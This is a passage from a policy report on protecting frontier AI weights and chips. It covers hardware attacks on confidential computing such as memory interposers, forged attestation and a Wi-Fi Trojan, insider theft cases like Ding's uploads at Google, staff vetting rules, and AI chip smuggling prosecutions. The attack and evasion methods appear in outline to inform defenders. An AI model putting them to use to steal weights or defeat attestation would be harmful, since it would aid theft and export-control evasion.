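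Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update cannot change the encryption engine, so it could not repair the chips already installed even if it wanted to. Its older consumer chips resisted this kind of attack because they varied the encryption on every write, but they could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. For its server chips, Intel raised that limit to a terabyte and dropped the variation. Sakurai (2026) concludes in *TEE Anchor*, a proposal discussed below, that waiting for a thorough hardware fix is unrealistic for now.

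### Forged reports and attacks by software

For a thief who wants model weights, a stolen attestation key is more useful than most of the data in a server's memory. The owner of the weights uses attestation reports to decide where to send the decryption key. With Intel's key from one genuine machine, Chuang and colleagues could sign reports for unprotected workloads. They also passed off an Nvidia report from another computer as one from their own machine. In principle, a thief could buy a server, extract its key away from any guards, and use the key to make an unprotected machine look safe. Guarding the data hall would not prevent this unless the owner also checked which chip had signed the report.

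An attacker may sometimes succeed without forging an attestation report. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that an attacker can divert a connection to a compromised machine after the customer has checked a genuine one. They tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the diversion, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The diversion works because attestation establishes which software is running but not where. This is also a problem for governments that hope to use attestation to locate exported chips.

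Two other attacks published in 2026 need no physical access. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes how hostile software on the host can read and change the memory of a protected AMD virtual machine or forge its attestation. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports using software alone to extract the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's older Milan processors. Chipmakers can often fix software flaws with updates, so these attacks may stop working sooner than those using interposers. But an operator that controls the host could use them without sending anyone into the hall, and the owner has to trust the operator to install the updates.

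The GPU itself has a better record, although researchers have also had less to examine. A researcher known as Kate disturbed the power supply of an Nvidia GA100, the chip in the A100 accelerator, and changed fuses that Nvidia had meant to lock. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* reports that this restored memory and processors that Nvidia had disabled on a cheaper card. She did not report extracting secret keys, and the chip is older than Nvidia's confidential computing, which began with the H100. The result is still a concern for a system whose security depends on fuses. Kate said that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had designed the circuit board for the attack, so such attacks may soon need less expertise.

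### Hidden hardware with a radio

A hardware Trojan is a malicious circuit that someone adds to a chip during design or manufacture. Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues at Sorbonne University built one that leaks a model's weights through slight changes to ordinary Wi-Fi signals (*Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, 2025). It hides one byte at the start of each transmission, or frame, where the intended receiver does not detect it. An eavesdropper within Wi-Fi range, about 30 to 50 metres indoors, collects the bytes and reassembles the model. The Trojan added about 1% to the logic in the transmitter's design.

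Barbaza and colleagues tested four small models, including image classifiers and a gesture recogniser. Over a good connection, even the largest model leaked within two hours. The programmable radio boards they used had no room left for an AI accelerator, so they supplied the weights from outside. The test therefore shows that the radio channel works, but it does not demonstrate a complete chip that steals the model it is running.

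The method is too slow for the models on a large campus. At one byte per frame, leaking the 2-terabyte model from earlier would take 2 × 10¹² frames, or more than six years at 10,000 frames a second, a generous rate for Wi-Fi. Data-centre accelerators also have no Wi-Fi transmitter to corrupt, and the attacker would have to recruit the chip's designer or manufacturer, which for an Nvidia GPU is far beyond what a local contractor could do.

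The Sorbonne attack is more plausible as a way to steal an encryption key than a large model, because a 256-bit key would fit into 32 frames. Earlier researchers built such channels mainly to steal keys, and a Trojan in a chip that handles keys could use some other signal that leaves the building. An owner could reasonably dismiss the attack as a threat to a large model but still see it as a reason to buy key-storage hardware carefully and keep wireless equipment out of the hall.

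### Lists of trusted machines and modules for weights

The quickest remedy is to accept attestation reports only from particular chips. Sakurai's TEE Anchor lets an organisation sign a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor it manages. Before sending a secret, the customer checks that the identifier in the attestation report matches one of these certificates, which takes about 5 milliseconds. A report signed with a key stolen from any other processor fails the check, because the chipmaker's certificate ties each attestation key to its processor. Intel and AMD have comparable schemes for their own products.

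This would stop a thief with a server in a distant workshop, but not one who can attack a listed machine. Sakurai explicitly excludes physical access to the organisation's machines from what the design protects against. If the landlord issues the certificates, a developer in Abu Dhabi learns only that a machine belongs to the landlord, who may be the party the developer fears. The developer would do better to keep its own list of processors that its staff have inspected, though it would still need to know who opens those servers afterwards.

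A more ambitious remedy is a secure module for weights. Banks already keep encryption keys in tamper-resistant devices that use the keys internally and never release them. A weight module would do the same for a model, taking in questions and sending out answers, and might erase the weights if someone opened the case. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research what would most improve AI security. They ranked wider use of confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-proof weight module eighth. The paper describes the module as something to be designed and built, so it is still a research goal that campuses cannot yet order.

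Much of the difficulty comes from the model's size. Each GPU in a GB300 rack has about 280 gigabytes of memory, so a 2-terabyte model needs at least eight GPUs, which account for about 15 kilowatts of the rack's power. The module would have to take in that much power, carry away the heat through coolant pipes and still detect anyone drilling through the case. Technicians could not open it to replace a failed part without destroying its contents, and a hall would need thousands of these modules to serve the public. A small module for a government client looks much more practical, because at 4 bits per weight the same model fits into two GPUs.

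Designers could also build more of the protection into the accelerator itself. Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator isolates its memory without relying on the main processor. The owner would then no longer have to trust Intel or AMD, but the design would not by itself protect the accelerator from physical attacks such as drilling.

### How likely an attack is in a guarded hall

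One successful experiment is enough to disprove the claim that an operator can never read what a protected processor is working on. The interposer results are strong evidence against that claim, because researchers repeated the basic finding on processors from two makers and with two types of memory, and the makers dispute its importance but not its truth. It would therefore be unwise to sign a contract that relies on confidential computing to keep the operator from reading data on the processors tested.

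The experiments do not show whether these attacks would succeed at a particular campus, because they were done on machines the researchers controlled, with time to make mistakes. The researchers also did not test the GB300, whose Nvidia Grace processors use memory that does not sit in the standard slots these interposers fit. This is only modestly reassuring for a developer, because the GB300 rack lacks the full protection that an attacker would otherwise have to defeat.

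Nobody seems to have measured how often guards would catch someone fitting an interposer. A thief would have to shut down a server, open it, fit the board and return it to service, and each step could leave a record on a camera or in a log. But hardware fails so often on a large site that a technician carrying a tray to a workbench attracts little attention, and the thief needs only one suitable machine among thousands. An operator that wanted the weights for itself would also control the cameras and logs.

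These uncertainties should affect how a developer uses the chips' protections, but the protections are still worth keeping on. If the software is up to date, encryption inside the server still stops an ordinary hacker who has taken over the operating system, and it forces other attackers to bring equipment and take risks. But for a developer placing its best model in the first halls at Abu Dhabi, the identity and loyalty of the people allowed to open a compute tray matter more than anything in an attestation report.

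## Insider cases and the rules for staff and visiting researchers

Every campus has to let some people near the weights to maintain the machines and study the models. The public record gives little idea of how often these people steal. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, and none seems to have come to light since. But this is weak evidence that no thefts have happened. If thieves had copied weights three times, and each theft had a 10% chance of becoming public, there would still be a 73% chance (0.9³) that none had become public.

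In February 2023, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and someone then posted the full model, including its weights, on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) classes this as accidental exposure because Meta had not meant to publish the weights and had protected them poorly. However, whoever posted the model presumably did so on purpose.

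### A year of uploads at Google

The best-documented insider theft from an AI company involved the design of its computing systems rather than a model. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and wrote software that helped GPUs run efficiently in its AI data centres. His job gave him access to confidential documents about the chips and the software that coordinates thousands of them. *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), the US Department of Justice's original indictment, describes how he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. He copied material from the originals into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them from Google's network.

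Google was reasonably careful by ordinary standards. It had guards, cameras and badge readers, and it limited access to the most sensitive files to staff who needed them for their work. Software logged transfers out of the network. Another system compared badge scans with network log-ins and raised an alert if an employee seemed to be in two places at once. According to the prosecutors, converting the files helped Ding avoid immediate detection.

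The small size of the theft probably helped too. The trade secrets filled more than 2,000 pages, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. At 3,000 characters a page, that is about 6 megabytes of text, or about 1/330,000 the size of the 2-terabyte model in the earlier examples. Under a cap of 1 megabit per second, a thief would need six months to copy that model out but only 48 seconds to copy the text of all 2,000 pages. Ding's case is therefore better evidence about the theft of know-how than about the theft of weights. RAND warns that know-how can leak even through conversations and visible screens.

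Google first noticed Ding's activity in December 2023, when he uploaded more files to a second personal account. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and did not plan to leave, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google did not yet know about his earlier uploads or his ties to two Chinese companies. One had offered him the post of chief technology officer in 2022, and he had founded the other, Zhisuan. Six days after signing the statement, he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing.

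On 29 December, three days after Ding resigned, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. The discovery came from a tip, according to The Wire China. Google then suspended his network access, locked his laptop and searched his past network activity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024). The search revealed his year of uploads, which had begun 19 months earlier. Camera footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China.

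The same search three weeks earlier would probably have exposed him. The delay mattered because the evidence at trial showed that he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning, which was after he had signed the statement. An operator that catches an employee making one forbidden transfer should search that person's whole history the same day.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage counts in August for lack of evidence that Ding had intended or known that the Chinese government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The evidence had to show what he intended or knew when he took the files, but he applied to a Chinese government talent programme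 later, in 2023.

Chhabria upheld the trade-secret counts and, at sentencing in September, called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Ding received a year in prison minus one day and must pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. He is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

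Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyer told the jury Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. The convictions establish that he stole them, but there seems to be no public evidence that anyone in China built a machine from them.

### Old colleagues and other employers

A case in Taiwan is closer to the conditions of a science park. The island's chip industry grew up around Hsinchu Science Park, where the chipmaker TSMC has its headquarters and many suppliers work near their customers. In August 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three engineers over secrets of TSMC's 2-nanometre process, its most advanced manufacturing method at the time. They alleged that one of the three had left TSMC for Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chip-making equipment, and had then asked former colleagues for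 confidential data to help his new employer qualify as a supplier of etching machines for the process. TSMC said its own monitoring had detected the unauthorised activity.

Something similar could easily happen on a campus, for example if an engineer leaves the data centre for a start-up in the science park but still has lunch with the old team. None of them would have to work for a foreign state or think of themselves as spies, so a security programme that looks only for foreign agents could miss them all.

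Insiders have also stolen technology from American defence firms. According to the US Department of Justice, an engineer named Chenguang Gong transferred more than 3,600 files from a company near Los Angeles, including technology for detecting missile launches, and a judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison. Peter Williams stole eight tools for exploiting zero-day flaws from a US defence contractor between 2022 and 2025, according to the US Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026). The State Department sanctioned a Russian broker in connection with the thefts.

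None of these people needed to break in, since they or their friends already had access. Ding and Williams took their material over many months, which gave their employers a long time to notice. A campus that reviews its logs may catch theft this slow. But a full copy of the weights fits on one drive, so a thief who has access to the file and can get a drive past the guards may need only an afternoon.

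Prosecuted cases also tend to involve the less careful thieves. Ding showed investors a slide that listed him among fewer than ten people in the world who could build computing platforms of that size. If he had stayed at Google and kept quiet, the uploads might never have been discovered. An employer that catches someone may prefer to dismiss them quietly rather than go through a public trial, and prosecutors bring only the cases they expect to prove. An insider working for a competent intelligence service would be harder to catch and convict than Ding. The number of known cases is therefore a minimum, and nobody has a sound way to estimate how many more there are.

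### Grades of access and the two-person rule

The SL5 draft assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, based on how much access the job gives to covered models and critical security systems. SenL-1 covers jobs with ordinary office access, and SenL-5 covers the custodians of the weights. The company reviews each job's level every year.

| Grade | Background check | What the employee agrees to |
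|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form | Also to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Form, plus interviews with the employee and referees | Also to give notice of travel and accept two-person approval |
| SenL-5 | As for SenL-4 | Also to follow special rules for custodians and accept restrictions after leaving |

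The form is modeled on the SF-86, on which applicants for a US security clearance disclose their personal history. Companies repeat the check every 18 months at the lowest grade and every 13 months at the highest. Monitoring is also stricter at higher grades, ranging from occasional criminal-record checks and account audits to intensive tracking of custodians' activity on protected systems.

Ding's uploads took less than 12 months, so he could have started and finished them between two checks, even at SenL-5. A duty to report second jobs would not have helped much either, because Google's employment agreement already restricted outside work and he told nobody about his companies. Such promises mainly give the employer grounds to dismiss someone later. The draft's entry lobbies would have been more useful against the badge trick, because they require more than one proof of identity and a colleague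 holding Ding's badge could supply only one.

The two-person rule depends less on honesty. Two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian, must approve any operation on the weights. The draft suggests enforcing this with cryptography, for example by giving each person only part of the key.

Requiring custodians to work in pairs is more effective when there are fewer of them. If each custodian has a 1% chance of being willing to steal, independently of the others, a group of 20 has an 18% chance of including at least one potential thief but less than a 2% chance of including two or more. For a group of 200, the chances are 87% and 60%. Two dishonest custodians would still have to find each other, and rotating the pairs makes this harder, but an intelligence service that had recruited both could introduce them. A developer should therefore appoint as few custodians as it can.

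The draft's rules for Red Zones, the hardened areas, work against this. Anyone without SenL-5, including staff at SenL-4, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Researchers who use the protected network have their desks in these zones, so a developer with 300 such researchers would have to give most of them SenL-5, the top grade, or pay escorts to sit beside them. A later version could fix this by separating permission to enter a Red Zone from authority over the weights.

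Staffing costs also rise. If "at all times" means day and night, keeping two people on duty takes 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time jobs before allowing for holidays and illness. Khazna averages only seven or eight specialists per site.

### Vetting under another country's law

Thiergart and colleagues call the five grades the strongest practical private version of government clearance, but doubt that they are enough for SL5. A company can ask questions, phone referees and search records it may legally see, but it cannot check names against intelligence files, and someone with a well-prepared false history may pass all its checks. The draft lists three possible remedies: working under classified government contracts, sharing information with the government, and new laws giving companies more power to check staff. It also treats two-person approval as partly making up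 for weak vetting.

State laws can limit monitoring even within the United States. The draft leaves open whether intensive monitoring is feasible in California, where many of the leading developers' employees work, and in Illinois. Both states have strict laws on personal data, background checks and biometric records. The draft also leaves open what should count as an equivalent check for people who are not US citizens and for offices abroad.

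On a campus in Abu Dhabi, almost everyone would fall into that gap. Most UAE residents are foreign nationals, so a typical maintenance team might include people who grew up in India, Egypt, the Philippines and Britain. A thorough check on a 40-year-old technician could require records from police in one country, a university in another and former employers in a third. Some of those institutions will not answer a private American company, so a check that takes six weeks for a colleague from California may never be finished.

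The host government could help, since it issues residence permits and has police records and contacts abroad. But a developer that asks for this help tells the host who its custodians are. If the developer also regards the host as a possible intruder, it has given that intruder a list of people to pressure, which the host could do by threatening their residence permits.

Splitting the approvals between countries would reduce this danger. One of the two people who approve an operation on the weights could work in a protected office in San Francisco. If officials in Abu Dhabi ordered the local custodian to cooperate, they would still have only one of the two approvals they needed. This would protect stored weights better than a running model, which is still exposed to whoever repairs the machines.

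### Research without a copy of the weights

Most visiting researchers never need the weights file, and those who do need access can often work with the model without taking a copy. The most detailed analysis of the risks is by Hurel and colleagues for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. They consulted 39 experts and held three workshops in late 2025, with support from Google, which has its own models to protect. They consider independent evaluators who test closed models, for example to find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon. This is a narrower group than the researchers who visit a science park.

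Hurel and colleagues distinguish three depths of access. With black-box access, an evaluator sends questions and sees answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word, or the ability to retrain the model on the evaluator's own data. White-box access includes the weights and the training data. Their matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to each type of harm. "High" means that the access is the main way to cause the harm, "medium" that it helps substantially, and "low" that it helps only a little or indirectly. These are some of the ratings:

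| What the visitor can do | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering with it | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions and see answers | Medium | Low | Not rated | Low |
| Read the model's internals | High | Medium | Not rated | High |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | Not rated | High | Medium |
| See the training data | Not rated | High | Medium | High |
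| Use the servers and their infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |

Asking a model questions gets a medium rating for theft, because a visitor can use the answers for a distillation attack. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this to its models. Logging and limiting questions is therefore sensible even for guests who stay in the seminar room.

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and two of them fit a campus poorly. Server access is rated only medium for theft, which seems too low when the visitor is a technician employed by a landlord the developer does not trust. The row for reading internals covers both researchers who see a few intermediate calculations and those who can open the whole model file, although the first group is much less able to steal the model. Science parks would need a separate row for each, because researchers who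 study how models work can often manage with the intermediate calculations.

Such a researcher could hand over code and receive only the results, as under the SL5 draft. This also avoids having to transfer intermediate calculations, which take up a lot of space. If one layer of a model produces 16,000 two-byte numbers for each token, a million tokens produce 32 gigabytes. Under the cap of 1 megabit per second, moving that out would take three days, while a chart summarising it would take seconds. A reviewer can also check a chart before it leaves, but can't usefully check 32 gigabytes of numbers.

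The researcher may not need the protected model for most of a project. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are good enough for developing a method and finding its mistakes. The researcher would then need the protected model only for the final runs, which take fewer hours to supervise. Similarly, someone adapting a model to Arabic medical records could retrain a smaller one. If only the large model will do, Hurel and colleagues recommend retraining it in a sandbox, a closed environment where a visitor's changes cannot reach the version other people use.

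Their other recommendations are routine administrative controls. The developer and the visitor's institution agree in advance on what the visitor may see, staff log and review each session, and accounts expire automatically. Automatic expiry matters more in a science park than for a handful of evaluators. If 1,000 visitors leave each year and staff forget to close 1% of their accounts, ten former visitors will still have working accounts.

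Official guidance on research security also covers the institutions that host visitors. In its *Trusted Research* advice, the British government asks universities to find out who their partners are, consider how others might use the results, and separate sensitive projects from open ones. Under US guidelines from 2024, institutions with at least $50 million a year in federal research money should have programmes for cybersecurity, foreign travel, staff training and export controls. Both are designed for a university or laboratory that employs its researchers and can give them instructions. A science park, however, is a landlord, and many of its tenants may be start-ups with ten employees and no security officer. The park would have to provide the training itself and put basic rules into its leases, such as separate networks and prompt notice when a tenant's employee leaves.

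### Nationality and the cost of suspicion

Many scientists object that research security ends up treating people as suspects because of where they were born, and their concern has some precedent. In 2018 the US Department of Justice began the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that also led to prosecutions of academics. It ended the programme in 2022, after critics said it had cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese origin, and the official in charge acknowledged that it had contributed to a perception of bias. A campus with the same reputation would lose good staff and visiting researchers.

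Strict rules can also make AI less safe. Hurel and colleagues think evaluators with white-box access probably judge a model's risks most accurately. They also cite a warning that overly strict access policies could concentrate power and hold back important research. A developer that shuts out independent evaluators to protect its weights may not learn what its model can do.

The known cases give little support to screening people by nationality. A ban on Chinese citizens would have excluded Ding, who had lived in the United States since 2010 and was a permanent resident. It might not have excluded Gong, who was also a US citizen, and it would not have excluded Williams, an Australian. The Taiwanese case involved a Japanese supplier. Four cases are too few to show which nationalities pose more risk, but they do show that thieves can be citizens of friendly countries and that buyers can come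 from allied ones.

States do put pressure on their own citizens, especially those with family at home, and security officers would be negligent to ignore this. The risk is a good reason to ask everyone with access to the weights about foreign ties and to offer help to anyone who comes under pressure, but a poor reason to exclude a whole nationality from a science park where nobody can reach the weights. It would be fairer to grade jobs by the access they give, as the SL5 draft does. Two people who do the same work would then go through the same checks, and most of the park's tenants would need hardly any.

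Heavy monitoring can also flag far more honest employees than thieves, because thieves are rare. If a campus has 2,000 workers, two of them thieves, and its software flags half of the thieves and 1% of the honest staff, it will flag about 20 honest people and one thief. A manager who treats each alert as proof will be wrong about 95% of the time. An alert should therefore start a quiet inquiry by someone who can look at the logs, and the employee should have a chance to explain before it affects their career. NIST notes that some insider crimes follow a pattern of grievances and conflicts at work, and humiliating honest employees could well create such grievances.

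Developers cannot always ignore a researcher's nationality. US export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even if the technology itself does not move. If the law requires a licence and the government refuses one, the developer has to deny the researcher access to that technology. It can still offer them an open model, a desk in the park and the same treatment as everyone else there.

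## Prosecutions for diverting AI chips

Chip diversion has led to far more court cases than weight theft. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) compares five American prosecutions involving 14 defendants. The United States has brought at least one more such case, and Taiwan and Singapore have also brought charges. Only some of the defendants have pleaded guilty, and much of the record therefore consists of prosecutors' allegations.

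### A buyer, a transit country and new labels

The alleged schemes are similar. Someone finds or sets up a company that a supplier will accept as a customer, and the company gives the supplier false documents about who will use the chips. The supplier delivers the chips to an address where it can legally send them. Workers then change the labels or boxes, and a freight company ships the chips to China or Hong Kong, usually through a third country.

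A buyer does not need a very convincing business record. In a case in Tampa, Florida, the buyer was Janford Realtor, which prosecutors say never completed a property deal. In Texas, Alan Hao Hsu used Hao Global, which he had founded in 2014. The company was inactive until October 2024, when it began buying Nvidia chips while operating from a vacant office suite, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*.

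The export rules explain the choice of transit country. At the time of these cases, advanced chips needed a licence for China but not for Malaysia or Singapore, so the paperwork for the first leg could look normal. The Justice Department alleges that ALX Solutions made at least 21 shipments to freight firms in those two countries, and that the supposed recipients never paid for them. In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences unless the buyer had its headquarters in the United States. Smugglers will presumably respond by routing chips through other countries.

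O'Neill (2025), a Commerce Department special agent, gives the fullest description of the relabelling in *Criminal Complaint*. He alleges that Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, hired workers through a group chat whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses". The warehouse firm believed they were engineers who had come to test the goods. The workers covered Nvidia's name and barcodes with SANDKYAN labels, a brand that does not seem to exist. Export forms then described such goods as adapters that needed no licence, and the export classification field was left blank.

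In May 2025 the warehouse firm's representative told agents about 14 pallets in New Jersey, with 26 more on the way. An undercover agent watched the relabelling two days later, and agents removed more than $30 million worth of GPUs and other equipment the next day. An invoice on one pallet named an Australian company as the buyer of 100 H200 GPUs and Australia as their destination. The people behind the shipment asked one of the workers for the lorry's number plate and any camera footage, so they apparently did not know who had taken the equipment.

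### The Super Micro servers

The largest case involves Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds AI servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three men: Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The company is not a defendant, and it told AP that the alleged conduct violated its policies and compliance controls.

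In the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

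Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, which was 5% of Super Micro's revenue over the period, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026). Prosecutors have not said publicly how much of the total reached China, except that at least $510 million worth allegedly went there between late April and mid-May 2025.

Bloomberg's unnamed sources identified Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok firm linked to Thailand's national AI initiative, and said that the Chinese company Alibaba was among the final customers. Alibaba denied any business ties with OBON or Super Micro and said that its data centres had never used banned Nvidia chips, according to AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*. If the sources are right about OBON, a buyer's connection with a government's AI programme does not guarantee that the chips will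 stay in the country.

As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang got the holds lifted. They also allege that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for the servers it was buying. These details come from a summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

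The defendants allegedly filled a rented warehouse with non-working replica servers for an audit in August 2025. The compliance team recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors say that the real servers were already in China and that one auditor was away from the site as a guest of the buyer.

In December the Commerce Department sent an officer to inspect Company-1's purchases. Shortly before the visit, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker unpacking dummies and using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. Sun then allegedly answered the officer's questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

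It is less clear whether the second staging worked. The Justice Department calls it an attempt to pass the inspection and does not say what the officer concluded. The public evidence that dummies can deceive a company's auditors is therefore stronger than the evidence that they can deceive a government inspector. But the people who allegedly staged the warehouse also helped arrange the audit, so it may not have been a fair test.

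Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts of conspiracy: to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). His plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask, and he will be sentenced in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang has not appeared in court, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Sun's plea and the camera footage make it hard to doubt that someone staged dummy servers, but they do not prove that Liaw knew about it.

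### Hsu, Lui and the cases in Asia

Hsu's case is the best established because he and his company, Hao Global, have pleaded guilty. It is part of Operation Gatekeeper, a federal investigation into chip smuggling run from Houston. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hao Global bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, and prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China. The local US attorney said in KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) that more than $50 million in funding came from companies and people with ties to China. He called it the first conviction in an AI chip diversion case.

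In late 2025, prosecutors charged two more people in the same operation, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. Yuan ran a Virginia company with a Beijing owner. He allegedly helped recruit people to inspect mislabelled chips and told them not to reveal that the chips were going to China.

Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles, faces three charges over servers worth more than $300 million, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). An FBI official said that Lui had sold them to the Chinese government. The indictment cites an order for 27 servers with H100 chips, for about $7.6 million. A packing list showed them going from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur, but an alleged accomplice soon emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China. In 2024 Lui's company received more than $176 million from two shipping firms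 based in Malaysia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). These remain allegations.

In another case, the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* alleges that three people sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California company to send to China through Thailand.

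Taiwanese prosecutors brought the case with the closest connection to a data centre. In August 2026 they charged nine people in connection with 130 Super Micro servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. The buyer, Flying Tiger Technology, had got onto Nvidia's list of approved customers and claimed that the servers would be installed in space rented from Chief Telecom. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports that Chief Telecom had too little power and bandwidth for the servers, and that the defendants allegedly knew this.

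Nvidia and Super Micro require their staff to visit the site before approving an order of more than eight servers. Prosecutors say that a distribution manager in Nvidia's Taiwan office sought approval by claiming that the visit had taken place. Of the 130 servers, 74 allegedly reached Chinese buyers, 50 of them through Indonesia and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. The authorities seized the other 56 in Taiwan.

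Malaysia and Singapore stepped up their inquiries in November 2026. Malaysia is investigating whether AI hardware imported by a subsidiary of Megaspeed later left the country. Singapore has charged an executive over questionable purchases of 917 servers, which may contain Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Neither country has yet shown publicly that the machines reached China.

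| Case | Hardware involved | What authorities say reached China | Guilty pleas and charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and Hao Global | $160.8 million, bought or sought | About $50 million | Both pleaded guilty |
| Fanyue Gong and Yuan | More than $30 million | None of this stock, which agents seized | Charged in late 2025 |
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion | At least $510 million | Sun pleaded guilty, Liaw denies the charges, Chang is at large |
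| Lui | More than $300 million | More than $300 million | Charged in 2026 |
| Flying Tiger, Taiwan | 130 servers | 74 servers | Nine people charged |
| Singapore purchases | 917 servers | Not established | An executive charged |

### How many chips get through

According to the Lui indictment, 27 servers cost $7.6 million, or about $281,000 each. A server of this type usually holds eight GPUs, so each GPU cost about $35,000. At that price, $510 million buys about 14,500 GPUs and $2.5 billion buys about 71,000. Newer chips cost more, so the true numbers in the Super Micro case are probably lower.

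The alleged total for the Super Micro, Lui and Hsu cases depends on how much of what Company-1 bought reached China in the Super Micro case. If only the $510 million worth did, the total is $860 million, or about 24,000 GPUs. If all of it did, the total is $2.85 billion, or about 81,000 GPUs, which is still less than a sixth of the 500,000 chips a year that the UAE might have imported under the 2025 draft agreement.

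A total based on prosecutions omits smugglers who haven't been caught. Erich Grunewald, who also co-wrote the IAPS study, and Tim Fist tried to estimate the whole trade in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They put the number of AI chips smuggled to China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of 140,000. They had no count to work from, so they relied on indirect evidence such as press reports.

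The Financial Times estimated that China obtained about $1 billion worth of advanced AI processors in the three months after the last major tightening of American controls, according to The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*. At $35,000 each, that would be about 28,000 chips. But The Next Web's *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* reports that B300 servers have sold in China for roughly double their American price. If the $1 billion was what Chinese buyers paid at double the American price, it bought only about 14,000 chips. At these rates, China would obtain between 57,000 and 114,000 chips over a full year, which is the same order of magnitude as the think tank's median, though for a different period.

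The ranges are wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smugglers get caught. If the known cases involve 24,000 GPUs, the total is 48,000 if those cases represent half of the trade and 480,000 if they represent a twentieth. Analysts also have to guess which chips the servers contained and how many of the purchased machines crossed the border. Different guesses about how many crossed make the higher figure for the Super Micro case nearly five times the lower one.

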